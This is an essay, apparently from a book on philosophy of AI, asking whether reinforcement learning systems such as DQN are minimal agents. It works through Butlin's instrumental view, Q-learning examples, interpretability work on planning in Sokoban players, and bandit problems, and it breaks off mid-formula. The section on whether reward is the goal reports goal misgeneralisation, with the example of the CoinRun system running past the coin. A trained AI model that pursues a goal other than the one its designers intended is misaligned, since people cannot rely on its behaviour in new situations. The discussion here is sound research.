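# Are reinforcement learning systems agents? The standard case and the exceptions

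## The conditions for agency and the reinforcement-learning setup

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, and to teach robots to walk. They call any such program an "agent". Philosophers use the same word for things that act rather than merely have effects, and it isn't obvious that the two uses apply to the same systems. Thermostats and spam filters also have effects, so if a program that has learned to play Go is an agent and they are not, some further feature must distinguish it from them.

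The field's use of the word "agent" does not establish that its systems are agents. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, explain in a footnote that engineers would write "controller" for "agent" and "control signal" for "action". They chose "agent" and "action" because these terms mean more to a wider audience. The mathematics is not much more help. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the field has a standard formal model of an environment but nothing comparable for an agent. They argue that a well-known learning algorithm might run inside an agent but is not a general account of what an agent is.

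This section uses "agent" in the thin sense that Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, calls minimal agency, the most basic distinction between things that are agents and things that are not. Humans make plans, feel emotions and reflect on their own motives, but Butlin takes none of this to be essential to agency. Calling a game-playing program a minimal agent therefore does not mean that it is conscious or responsible for anything. An agent's activity must be something that can go well or badly by some standard, which excludes a glacier changing the landscape. Agency must also involve more than this, since a heart can pump well or badly and nobody thinks that a heart is an agent.

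### Russell and Norvig's definition and three further conditions

The best-known definition of an agent in artificial intelligence comes from a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (2010) textbook. *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators, the parts that carry out its outputs. A robot, for example, senses with cameras and acts with motors, while a software agent receives keystrokes and files and displays text on a screen.

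Nearly everything passes this test. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, and *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a category, and Russell and Norvig include one, which sorts satellite pictures, in their table of agent types. They also say that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

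Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. That is reasonable in a book about designing programs, but their definition can't help us decide whether reinforcement learning systems are agents, because every AI system meets it.

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) needed a stricter definition of agency for *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. Their report draws a checklist of properties from scientific theories of consciousness to help judge how likely it is that a given AI system is conscious. Agency was a candidate for the list because most of the theories they discuss refer to it in some way. But a property that every system has cannot separate the stronger candidates for consciousness from the weaker ones, so they add three conditions to Russell and Norvig's definition.

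- **The system's outputs affect its later inputs.** Without this interaction loop, a system can only respond to inputs one at a time, and there is no environment with which it interacts.
- **The system pursues goals.** Pursuing a goal ordinarily means selecting outputs because they will change the environment in a way that brings the goal within easier reach of later outputs.
- **The system has learned to produce outputs that serve its goals.** This comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an output is an action only if the system's own sensitivity to the benefit of that output explains it. Learning to produce beneficial outputs is how such sensitivity shows itself.

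The second condition leans on the first, since a system cannot work its way towards anything if its outputs leave its situation as it was. Russell and Norvig have a distinction of their own that covers the same ground. In tasks that they call sequential, such as chess, a decision now can affect every decision that follows. In tasks that they call episodic, each decision stands alone: a machine that spots defective parts on an assembly line has no influence over whether the next part is defective. (The word is a trap. In reinforcement learning an "episode" is a whole run of connected steps, nearly the reverse.)

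The third condition separates much animal behaviour from the behaviour of plants, whose responses come from evolution, and of thermostats, whose responses come from their designers. It is also the condition most open to challenge, since philosophers dispute whether agency requires learning. Butlin and colleagues think there is a strong case that typical reinforcement learning systems meet all three conditions. In a footnote they name a possible exception, bandit systems, which learn from reward although their outputs do not affect their later inputs. They do not claim that reinforcement learning is the only way to meet the conditions.

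The agency item on the report's final checklist covers learning from feedback and selecting outputs to pursue goals, but it no longer requires that outputs affect inputs. Butlin and colleagues had adopted the working assumption that consciousness depends only on the computations a system performs. Suppose two systems perform the same computations, but the first system's inputs depend on its outputs, while the second's follow the same pattern by coincidence. On the working assumption, the two systems cannot differ in consciousness, so consciousness cannot require that outputs affect inputs. An account of agency doesn't have to make this assumption, so it can keep the requirement.

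### Inputs, outputs and rewards

Whether a reinforcement learning system meets the three conditions depends on what it does. In Sutton and Barto's formal scheme, time runs in steps. At step t the system receives a state, Sₜ, which represents its environment, and uses it to produce an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is always a single number, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. Then the cycle repeats. "State" and "action" are the field's names for input and output. An "action" may be just a voltage applied to a motor, so calling an output an "action" does not show that it is one in Dretske's sense.

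What the environment does next is a matter of probabilities. The transition probability

p(s′ | s, a)

is the chance that the next state will be s′, given that the present state is s and the system has just produced action a. For any given s and a, these chances add up to 1 over all the possible next states. The interaction loop is visible in this expression. If the value of p were the same whichever a one put in, the system's outputs would make no difference to what it met next. A second quantity, the expected reward r(s, a), gives the reward that tends to follow action a in state s.

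One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base and recharge. Recharging changes the battery from low to high and waiting leaves it low, each with probability 1. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

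A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Learning consists in changing the policy in the light of experience, and the aim is a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is worth γ to the power k − 1 times what it would be worth if it came immediately.

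Suppose the robot's battery is low, waiting brings in an average of 1 can per step, and searching on a high battery brings in 4. (Searching on a low battery is too risky to consider.) Waiting for two steps is worth 1 + γ, while recharging and then searching is worth 0 + 4γ. If γ is 0.9, these come to 1.9 and 3.6, so recharging first is better even though it earns nothing itself. If γ is 0, only the first step counts, so waiting is better, 1 to 0. Recharging first becomes better when γ exceeds one third. Sutton and Barto call a system with γ at 0 "myopic" and note that it loses nothing in the special case where its outputs influence only the immediate reward. In general, though, taking the largest immediate reward can prevent a system from getting larger ones later.

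Many tasks divide into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, after which the environment resets and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Other tasks have no natural end, and in these, discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. For example, if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

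The scheme also defines the boundary between the system and its environment. Anything the system cannot change arbitrarily counts as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and the calculation of its reward. The boundary marks the limit of the system's control, which may lie well inside the machine's casing. A complicated robot may contain several "agents" operating at once, each with its own boundary.

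Sutton and Barto build goals into reinforcement learning through their reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. Abel and colleagues count this hypothesis among the three dogmas they identify. They cite a proof that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences obey five axioms. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, so a goal that involves incomparable values will not fit. Even if every goal could be expressed as a reward, it would not follow that a system that learns from reward has a goal, which is what the second condition requires. An engineer who writes a reward function has specified what the engineer wants, and it takes a further argument to show that the machine is pursuing anything.

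A distinction in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, suggests looking for that argument in the learning method, since it is the learner's agency that is in doubt. They warn that "reinforcement learning" names both a class of problems and the class of methods that solve them, and that conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion. An output now can affect which rewards are available later because of how the problem is set up, but whether a particular learner picks up on such effects depends on its method.

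### Supervised learning and AlexNet

The usual contrast is with supervised learning, in which the system gets the right answer for every example it trains on. Butlin takes the definition from Russell and Norvig. There is a training set of N pairs,

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (x_N, y_N),

and some unknown function f that yields the correct output y for each input x. The task is to find a function h that comes close to f.

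His example is AlexNet, an image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in 2012 and an early landmark of deep learning. AlexNet is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable weights, and it sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives a picture and gives a probability to each category. The training procedure then uses the correct label to adjust the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the answer more accurate. Over many pictures, AlexNet gives the correct label the highest probability more and more often.

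AlexNet's training differs from the can-collecting robot's in two ways. First, AlexNet's feedback specifies the correct output, whereas the robot's reward of 1 indicates only how well that step went, not whether another action would have gone better. Second, AlexNet's answers don't affect which pictures it sees next, so it fails the first of the three conditions. If pursuing a goal means changing one's situation to reach it, AlexNet also fails the second condition.

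### Dretske's account and the instrumental view

Whether AlexNet meets the third condition is a harder matter, and it is the point at which Butlin parts company with Dretske. On Dretske's account, action is behaviour that thought governs, and learning is what puts thought in charge. As Butlin sets it out, an output of type B is an action when three clauses hold:

1. The system has internal states of some type R, which correlate with a feature E of the environment.
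2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this in part because R-states correlate with E.

Butlin illustrates the clauses with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view (clause 1). While exploring, the bird pecks at some red pellets and finds them palatable, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking (clause 2). The connection forms because the visual state correlates with red pellets. If the state had correlated with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection would not have formed (clause 3).

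The third clause matters most philosophically. Dretske wanted the inner state to cause behaviour because of what it represents, since a state can cause something without its content mattering at all. In the bird, the correlation with red pellets helps explain why the state came to control the pecking. The state now serves the bird as an indicator of red pellets, and Dretske was willing to say that the bird thinks, or believes, that there are red pellets in front of it.

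Butlin argues that Dretske's account wrongly counts AlexNet as an agent. After some training, a certain pattern of activity inside the network will correlate with pictures of pandas. AlexNet learns to give the panda category a high probability when that pattern is active, and it learns this because of the correlation. Training tends to preserve the weights that lead from the pattern to the right label and to alter those that lead elsewhere. This meets all three of Dretske's conditions, so on his account labelling a panda is an action, and AlexNet is an agent. Butlin finds this unacceptable because AlexNet pursues no goal. It has the function of classifying pictures, but the heart has a function too, and that doesn't make it an agent.

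A follower of Dretske could accept the result and say that AlexNet is a very simple agent. That sounds odd, which is a weak objection by itself, but Butlin also gives an account of how functions differ from goals. On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever led to earlier parts of its type being selected. Training works like selection because it keeps the weights whose effects are right, so the features of a trained network have functions too. A goal, however, belongs to a whole system. A system has a goal when we can explain its outputs by what they tend to contribute to greater reward over a run of interaction. Accuracy is not a goal of AlexNet in this sense, because its outputs don't contribute to anything beyond getting each picture right, and no answer makes a later one easier.

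From this comes the claim that Butlin names the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as the result of a process that includes learning; and
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value.

The first clause keeps Dretske's learned selectivity, and the second adds sensitivity to instrumental value, in a technical sense. Instrumental value is the worth of an output as a means to later reward. For example, recharging has instrumental value for a robot if it brings no reward itself but helps the robot get reward later. To be sensitive to instrumental value, a process must be influenced by information about which inputs follow from which combinations of input and output. It must also have the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over episodes of interaction with the environment.

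This is a bold claim because "if and only if" makes the two conditions sufficient for agency as well as necessary, so any system that meets both is an agent, however small or simple. Butlin based the view on a single contrast between two kinds of machine learning, and he says that living things would be a proper test of it. If the view implied that most animals are not agents, that would count against it.

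On the instrumental view, an agent's learning must respond to how useful its outputs are as means, and Butlin warns against treating the two clauses as separate requirements. A robot programmed to take the shortest way through a particular maze produces outputs that are useful as means without having learned anything, while AlexNet has learned but its outputs are not means to anything. Suppose an engineer rewired AlexNet so that each label it gave determined which picture it saw next. This would create an interaction loop and meet the first of the three conditions from the consciousness report. But the training procedure would still compare each label with the correct one for that picture, ignoring which picture came next. AlexNet still could not learn to give a label for the sake of what it led to, so on the instrumental view it still would not be an agent.

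## A system that learns video games from the score

The standard example of a reinforcement learning system is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which in 2015 reached human-level performance on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Butlin compares it with AlexNet, another deep neural network from roughly the same period that also takes in grids of pixels. But DQN's outputs are the moves a human player could make with a joystick, and its reward comes from the game score. Nobody programs in the rules of the game or tells DQN which moves are good. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, DQN's developers used the same network design and training procedure for every game, though a network trained on one game could not play another well.

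Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the scale on which the developers compared DQN with people:

100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play comes out at 0 and a professional games tester at 100.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, a more recent system that also learns from pixels and the score by Q-learning, the method that gave DQN its name. Wayfarer also discovers skills during play, such as descending a ladder, and can choose a whole skill as it would a single joystick move. Lintunen and Machado trained it on ten games on which progress had been unusually slow. Its median score was 0.69 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1, the best result so far for a system that learns from a single stream of play. In one game, *Pitfall!*, neither Wayfarer nor any system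 they compared it with scored above zero.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning estimates, for each state s and action a, how much reward will follow if the system takes a in s and then carries on with the actions it rates best. The symbol for this estimate is Q(s, a). After every step the system revises its estimate for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

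Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is the discount factor, as before. The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in square brackets is the temporal difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one made a step later.

An example game has two states. In state 1, the action "quick" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "go" gives no reward and leads to state 2. In state 2, "go" gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0.

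On the first run the system happens to choose "go" both times. In state 1 it receives nothing, and its best estimate for state 2 is still 0, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the estimate doesn't change. In state 2 it receives 10 and the episode ends. There is no next state to count, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10. Half of that is 5, which becomes the estimate for "go" in state 2.

On the second run, "go" in state 1 again pays nothing. But now it leads to a state with an estimate of 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for "go" in state 1 rises to 2.25. The estimate for "quick" can never exceed 1, because each try moves it half of the remaining distance towards 1. After two runs, then, the system rates "go" above anything that "quick" could reach, although "go" has never earned a point in state 1. Further runs continue the pattern:

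| Runs of "go", then "go" | Estimate for "go" in state 1 | Estimate for "go" in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

The two columns approach 9 and 10. With a discount factor of 0, the estimate for state 1 would stay at 0 for ever.

The system has to try "go" to find the 10. If it had started with "quick", that estimate would have risen to 0.5 while the others stayed at 0, and a system that always chose the output with the highest estimate would never have tried "go". Q-learning systems therefore need some way to explore, and the simplest is to produce a random output now and then. In some games this hardly helps. According to Lintunen and Machado, reaching an important item in *Private Eye*, a detective game, takes about 600 moves in the correct order. Random moves will almost never produce such a sequence, which is why Wayfarer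 also explores with whole skills.

A table of three numbers is enough for the two-state game. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table, so DQN uses its neural network to estimate Q from the pixels, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. DQN also stores past steps and trains on samples of them, which is called experience replay. Google Research reports that DQN performed far worse without it.

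### DQN and the three conditions

DQN has an interaction loop, since each move changes what appears on the screen next. It also meets Dretske's learning requirement in the same way AlexNet does.

Butlin counts DQN as an agent because its learning is sensitive to instrumental value. The update rule meets both parts of his definition of sensitivity. The term Q(s′, a′) depends on which state followed the action, so every update uses information about what led to what. The rule also has the function of raising total reward over an episode.

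DQN's training differs from supervised learning, although both move a network's output towards a target number. Butlin grants that the true Q-function plays a part in DQN's training rather like that of the true labelling function in AlexNet's. But DQN never receives the true Q-value of a move. It receives only the immediate change in the score and has to construct the rest of the target from its own estimate for the next screen, a step that AlexNet's training doesn't include. In the second run of the two-state game, the target for "go" in state 1 was 4.5, and all of it came from what the system had learned about state 2.

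DQN's agency, on this account, comes by degrees. At the start of training its moves are close to random, and learning explains none of them. As training goes on, learning explains more and more, and Butlin concludes that a reinforcement learning system becomes an agent gradually. (He thinks that it remains one after training stops.)

### Monte Carlo control and R-Max

Q-learning is one of several methods that make a learner sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Monte Carlo control, which is also model-free, runs a fixed policy for many complete episodes and records how much reward followed each action in each state. It averages these totals, shifts the policy towards the actions with the higher averages, and repeats. Because it needs complete episodes, it works only for tasks that end.

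In the two-state game, choosing "go" twice in a single run gives a total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for "go" in state 1, compared with 1 for "quick". Monte Carlo control therefore reaches in one run the value that Q-learning approaches over many. However, it does not record that "go" leads to state 2. It would learn the same value if "go" gave a reward of 9 immediately and ended the episode.

Butlin accepts this as enough for agency because the state that an action leads to still influences learning through the reward that follows. Of the methods he approves, this one fits his definition most loosely. A Monte Carlo learner is sensitive to instrumental value in that this value affects what it learns, but it cannot distinguish instrumental value from immediate value.

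R-Max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is model-based and far more explicit. It keeps one table of the state to expect after each action and another of the rewards to expect. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward for every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the best sequence. Looking two steps ahead in the two-state game, it calculates 9 for "go" followed by "go" (with the same discount) and 1 for "quick". If it looked only one step ahead, it would calculate 0 for "go" and choose "quick". A good model of the environment therefore isn't enough unless the system uses it to look past the next reward.

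Butlin's view covers all three methods because it concerns what the process responds to, not how it responds. Q-learning passes information about reward back to the actions that led to it, while R-Max plans ahead using a model. Many systems combine methods. Wayfarer, for example, adds up the actual rewards over several steps, as Monte Carlo control does, and then estimates the rewards after that, as Q-learning does.

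### How a whole system comes to have a goal

So far this shows that DQN's learning responds to the later effects of its outputs. The condition that agents pursue goals sounds stronger, and Butlin's argument that DQN meets it starts from the idea of a biological function.

Butlin ties functions to selection, but a thing can persist because of its effects without having a function. In an example by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but nobody thinks poisoning people is the leak's function. Butlin therefore follows Nicholas Shea, who picks out particular processes that create functions instead of offering one general rule. Two of these processes are natural selection and learning from feedback. Both can build complex systems bit by bit, and both enable those systems to produce certain outcomes reliably.

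Butlin describes these processes as sharing five elements: an entity with features that can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. In natural selection, the entity is a population and the feedback is reproductive success. For AlexNet, the entity is the network, its features are combinations of weights, and the feedback is the correct label.

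Goals need a richer kind of feedback. DQN receives a reward together with the next input, and the relation between them determines how it changes. As a result, some of its outputs can be explained in a way that none of AlexNet's can. For example, the learner in the two-state game chooses "go" in state 1 because "go" has tended to contribute to a larger total over the episode. That explanation refers to a sequence of outputs and inputs. Butlin assigns goals to whole systems because the whole system takes part in this sequence, not some group of weights within it. The goal sets a standard for each move, by which a move that earns a point now but loses the game later is bad.

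Butlin intends his account of goals to pick out exactly the same systems as his account of agency, so neither account can serve as independent evidence for the other. A description of how DQN learns will not persuade someone who doubts that it has a goal, because they doubt that learning in this way is enough for having one. The account does explain how a machine could have goals without conscious aims, and it gives a reason for drawing the line between DQN and AlexNet in particular.

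The phrase "whole system" is somewhat hard to apply to Wayfarer. Its main network learns from the game score, but the network that controls its skills learns from rewards that Wayfarer generates internally. Another network finds features of the game that change slowly during play, and each skill receives reward for increasing or decreasing one of them. In *Pitfall!*, a fifth of the way through training, Wayfarer had one skill that crossed a deadly puddle and another that leapt over holes and climbed back out after falling in. Wayfarer never achieved a positive score, so the game score can't explain much of this behavior. The internal rewards explain it well, and Butlin's definition doesn't require reward to come from outside. Each skill therefore seems to have its own goal, and the complete program seems to contain several agents.

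### The objection from habit

Psychologists who study animal learning instead distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's behaviour is intentional action only if it depends on a belief that the behaviour will bring about some outcome and a desire for that outcome. The classic test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less than before, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with how much it now wants the food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

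Q-learning fails this test. Suppose the learner in the two-state game has completed four runs, so that it rates "go" in state 1 at 6.19, and has tried "quick" often enough to rate it close to 1. If it is then started in state 2 over and over, with "go" now earning no reward, its estimate for state 2 falls towards 0. Back in state 1, it still chooses "go", because the 6.19 has not changed. It rates "quick" higher only after three more runs from state 1, which lower the estimate for "go" to 3.09, 1.55 and then 0.77. An R-Max system with an up-to-date reward table would switch immediately, because looking two steps ahead would now give it 0 for "go" and 1 for "quick".

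Some writers on action accept the consequence. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, considers only model-based accounts of choice because its subject is intentional action. It argues that even these accounts don't capture everything people can do. A person can decide in advance to do an unpleasant job early in the week and stick to that decision, whereas a standard model-based learner re-evaluates its options at each step.

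Butlin replies that he is using "goal" in another sense. His subject is only minimal agency, not the difference between goal-directed and habitual behavior in animals, or what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. He also argues against defining action by what happens at the moment of output, such as reasoning about consequences. Such a definition would group DQN with AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning of that sort. Yet the two produce their outputs for very different reasons, and in this respect DQN resembles systems like R-Max, which do reason at the moment of output.

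This argument will persuade only those who already think that DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not. A defender of the psychologists' criterion could reply that neither is an agent. The better reason to side with Butlin is that habits are ordinarily things people do. Somebody who locks the front door from habit, without thinking about burglars, has still locked the door, and a definition of minimal agency that excluded this would be too narrow.

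The contrast is also less sharp in real systems than in the two-state game. With experience replay, a learner can learn again from a stored step from state 1 to state 2 after its estimate for state 2 has dropped, and so lower its estimate for "go" in state 1 without returning there. Stored steps in which "go" gave a reward of 10 will counteract this until newer ones replace them. Lintunen and Machado suggest viewing the store of past steps as a kind of model and replay as a kind of planning.

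### Planning inside a model-free Sokoban player

Another reply to the objection is that "model-free" describes how engineers train a system, and a network trained that way might still compute something very like a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans in a system that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The system was a network of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It had trained on 250 million steps without any built-in model of the game, and it went through three rounds of internal computation before each move.

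Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To test whether the network formed plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which implies that the network's activity contained information about future moves.

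They then made the player stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions became more accurate over these rounds, as expected if the network was improving a plan. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more anecdotal, consisting largely of examples in which the decoded plan first takes a shorter but blocked route and then changes to a longer one that works.

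The strongest results come from altering the network's plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the choice was about where the player walks, and in another 200 it was about where a box goes. Without intervention, the player took the short route. The researchers then used directions learned by the probes to alter the network's activity, marking the squares on the short route as ones the player would never use and the start of the long route as the way to go. For the walking routes, the player switched to the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer of the network was altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random alterations of similar size. For the box routes, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent with the learned directions and 4 to 32 per cent with random alterations. The decoded plans therefore affect what the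 player does, though less dependably for boxes than for walking.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) show more clearly, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, how a network could do this without a model. They studied a similar Sokoban player, whose activity falls into channels, each a grid that matches the board. They identified 59 channels that hold the plan. High activity on a square in one of them typically means that the player or a box will leave that square in a certain direction. When they wiped the memory of these channels at each step, the proportion of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference, since wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent.

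The connections between these channels build paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route take over. These connections encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a transition model, which a model-free learner supposedly lacks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same arrangement in four other networks they trained separately. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that this type of player learns to "pace", using up moves before it acts, and that its plan improves with the extra computation.

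In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, these experiments are mainly evidence about belief. The Sokoban player carries information about what its moves will do, and Bush and colleagues give examples in which it changes its plan when walls appear or disappear. The experiments provide little evidence about desire, because a devaluation test would have to change what a box on a target is worth, not just the plan. The results also don't show that DQN goes beyond habit. Sokoban is fully visible and has no element of chance, and Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic system can learn to plan in a generic environment. So although some model-free systems go beyond habit, the claim that DQN is an agent still depends on accepting that habits can be actions.

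### Whether reward is the goal

Another objection is that although training by reward produces goals, or something close to them, reward itself is not the goal. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, cautions that a system trained by reinforcement learning may not adopt its reward function as its goal, and cites Alexander Turner, who has argued this since 2022. On Turner's view, reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever produced the rewarded outputs. The trained network need not represent reward or steer towards it. Turner would prefer the word "reinforcement", which less strongly suggests that the system is seeking something pleasant.

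The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on levels where a rewarded coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the system often ran past it to the end of the level. It still got over the obstacles on the way, so it hadn't simply broken down. During training, getting the coin and running to the right had earned exactly the same reward, so training on that reward could not favour one over the other. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

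Wayfarer may be a newer case, although Lintunen and Machado present it as a success. They tested skills that Wayfarer had learned in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an exploration game, in rooms it had never entered. One skill had been rewarded for changing a slowly varying feature of the game. In a new room, it moved left and toward ropes, and even toward a pole that looked like a rope. This is useful in the game, but the reward did not measure movement toward ropes. Moving along ropes may also have changed the rewarded feature in the new room, in which case the skill was still pursuing its reward. Settling this would require a test that separates the ropes from the feature, as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level.

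Turner's argument applies less directly to Q-learning than to methods that adjust a policy without estimating values. A Q-learner estimates future reward and uses those estimates to choose its outputs, so in a plain sense it steers by expected reward. But the estimates come from features of the screen. If the right-hand end of the level had always coincided with high reward in training, a Q-learner could well rate moves to the right highly wherever the coin was.

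Butlin's account is consistent with the CoinRun result, because it holds that a system's history determines its goal. A heart that fails at high altitude still has the function of pumping blood, and a system that runs past the coin still has the goal of greater reward, even though it has done badly by that standard. The account is therefore of little use for predicting behaviour in new situations, since two systems with the same training could run towards different things on a new level and would still have the same goal on Butlin's account. Anyone who wants to predict what a trained system will do needs the sense of "goal" that Turner and Ward have in mind, which concerns what the system now steers towards.

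The disagreement has limited bearing on whether these systems are agents. If a system that heads for the coin is pursuing a goal, so is one that heads for the end of the level over whatever obstacles it meets, and the dispute in such cases is over which goal the system has. Turner's argument casts doubt on whether a system meets the condition at all only if the trained network turns out to be a collection of separate reactions with no common aim. Butlin would still call such a system an agent if the right kind of learning had produced the reactions, but someone with a forward-looking notion of goals would not.

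The idea that learning functions to promote reward may be harder to defend for animals. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) distinguishes two roles for reward, which are supplying the signal that updates an agent's estimates and being what the agent tries to achieve. Standard reinforcement learning uses one number for both. He argues that humans and other animals instead try to achieve a further quantity, which he calls basic value, and that their reward signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Temporal difference learning can still arrive at the right estimates if the signals aren't systematically misleading. A creature whose basic value was healthy eating but whose reward signal was sugar would learn the wrong estimates.

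Butlin's definition requires a learning process that functions to promote a specific form of feedback. If de Font-Reaulx is right, an animal's learning functions to promote basic value, and the feedback is only evidence of that value. The instrumental view would then need rewording to cover animals, and Butlin regards covering them as the view's proper test. DQN would meet either version of the definition, because the game score is both the feedback it learns from and the standard of its success.

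## The multi-armed bandit

Every move that DQN makes in a video game changes what it faces next. In a multi-armed bandit problem, no choice does. The name comes from slot machines, which gamblers used to call one-armed bandits. A gambler has a row of machines, or "arms", and a limited number of pulls. Each arm pays out at random around an average of its own, which the gambler doesn't know and which stays the same throughout. The only way to find out about an arm is to spend a pull on it, and that pull could have gone to an arm that has already paid well. (A contextual bandit, such as a news recommender that knows something about each reader before it picks a story, adds information about the present situation.)

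A learner's aim is the largest expected total reward over all its pulls. Researchers often measure how far it falls short. Suppose the best arm pays μ* on average and the arm that the learner pulls at step t pays μ(aₜ) on average. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, define the regret over T pulls as

R_T = [μ* − μ(a₁)] + [μ* − μ(a₂)] + … + [μ* − μ(a_T)]

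In a bandit with two arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, one arm might average 0.7 and the other 0.4. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.3 to the regret, whatever reward that pull gives, so 20 such pulls in a run of 100 give a regret of 6. Only the researchers who set up the arms can calculate the regret, because the learner has no access to the true averages.

### Four rules for choosing an arm

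The simplest rule is the greedy one, which is to pull the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose a greedy learner tries each of the two arms once, and the better arm pays 0 while the worse one pays 1. This happens 12 times in 100. The better arm now has an average of 0, and the worse arm's average can never fall that low, because it has paid out once. The learner never returns to the better arm, and its regret grows by 0.3 with every pull.

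Epsilon-greedy avoids this trap. With a small probability ε (epsilon) it pulls an arm at random, and otherwise it is greedy, so it eventually tries the better arm again. But it never stops exploring. With two arms and ε at 0.1, half of the random pulls go to the worse arm, so even after thousands of pulls the learner pulls the worse arm about 5 times in every 100.

UCB1 explores where it has the least evidence. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". At pull number t, it chooses the arm with the highest value of

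average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

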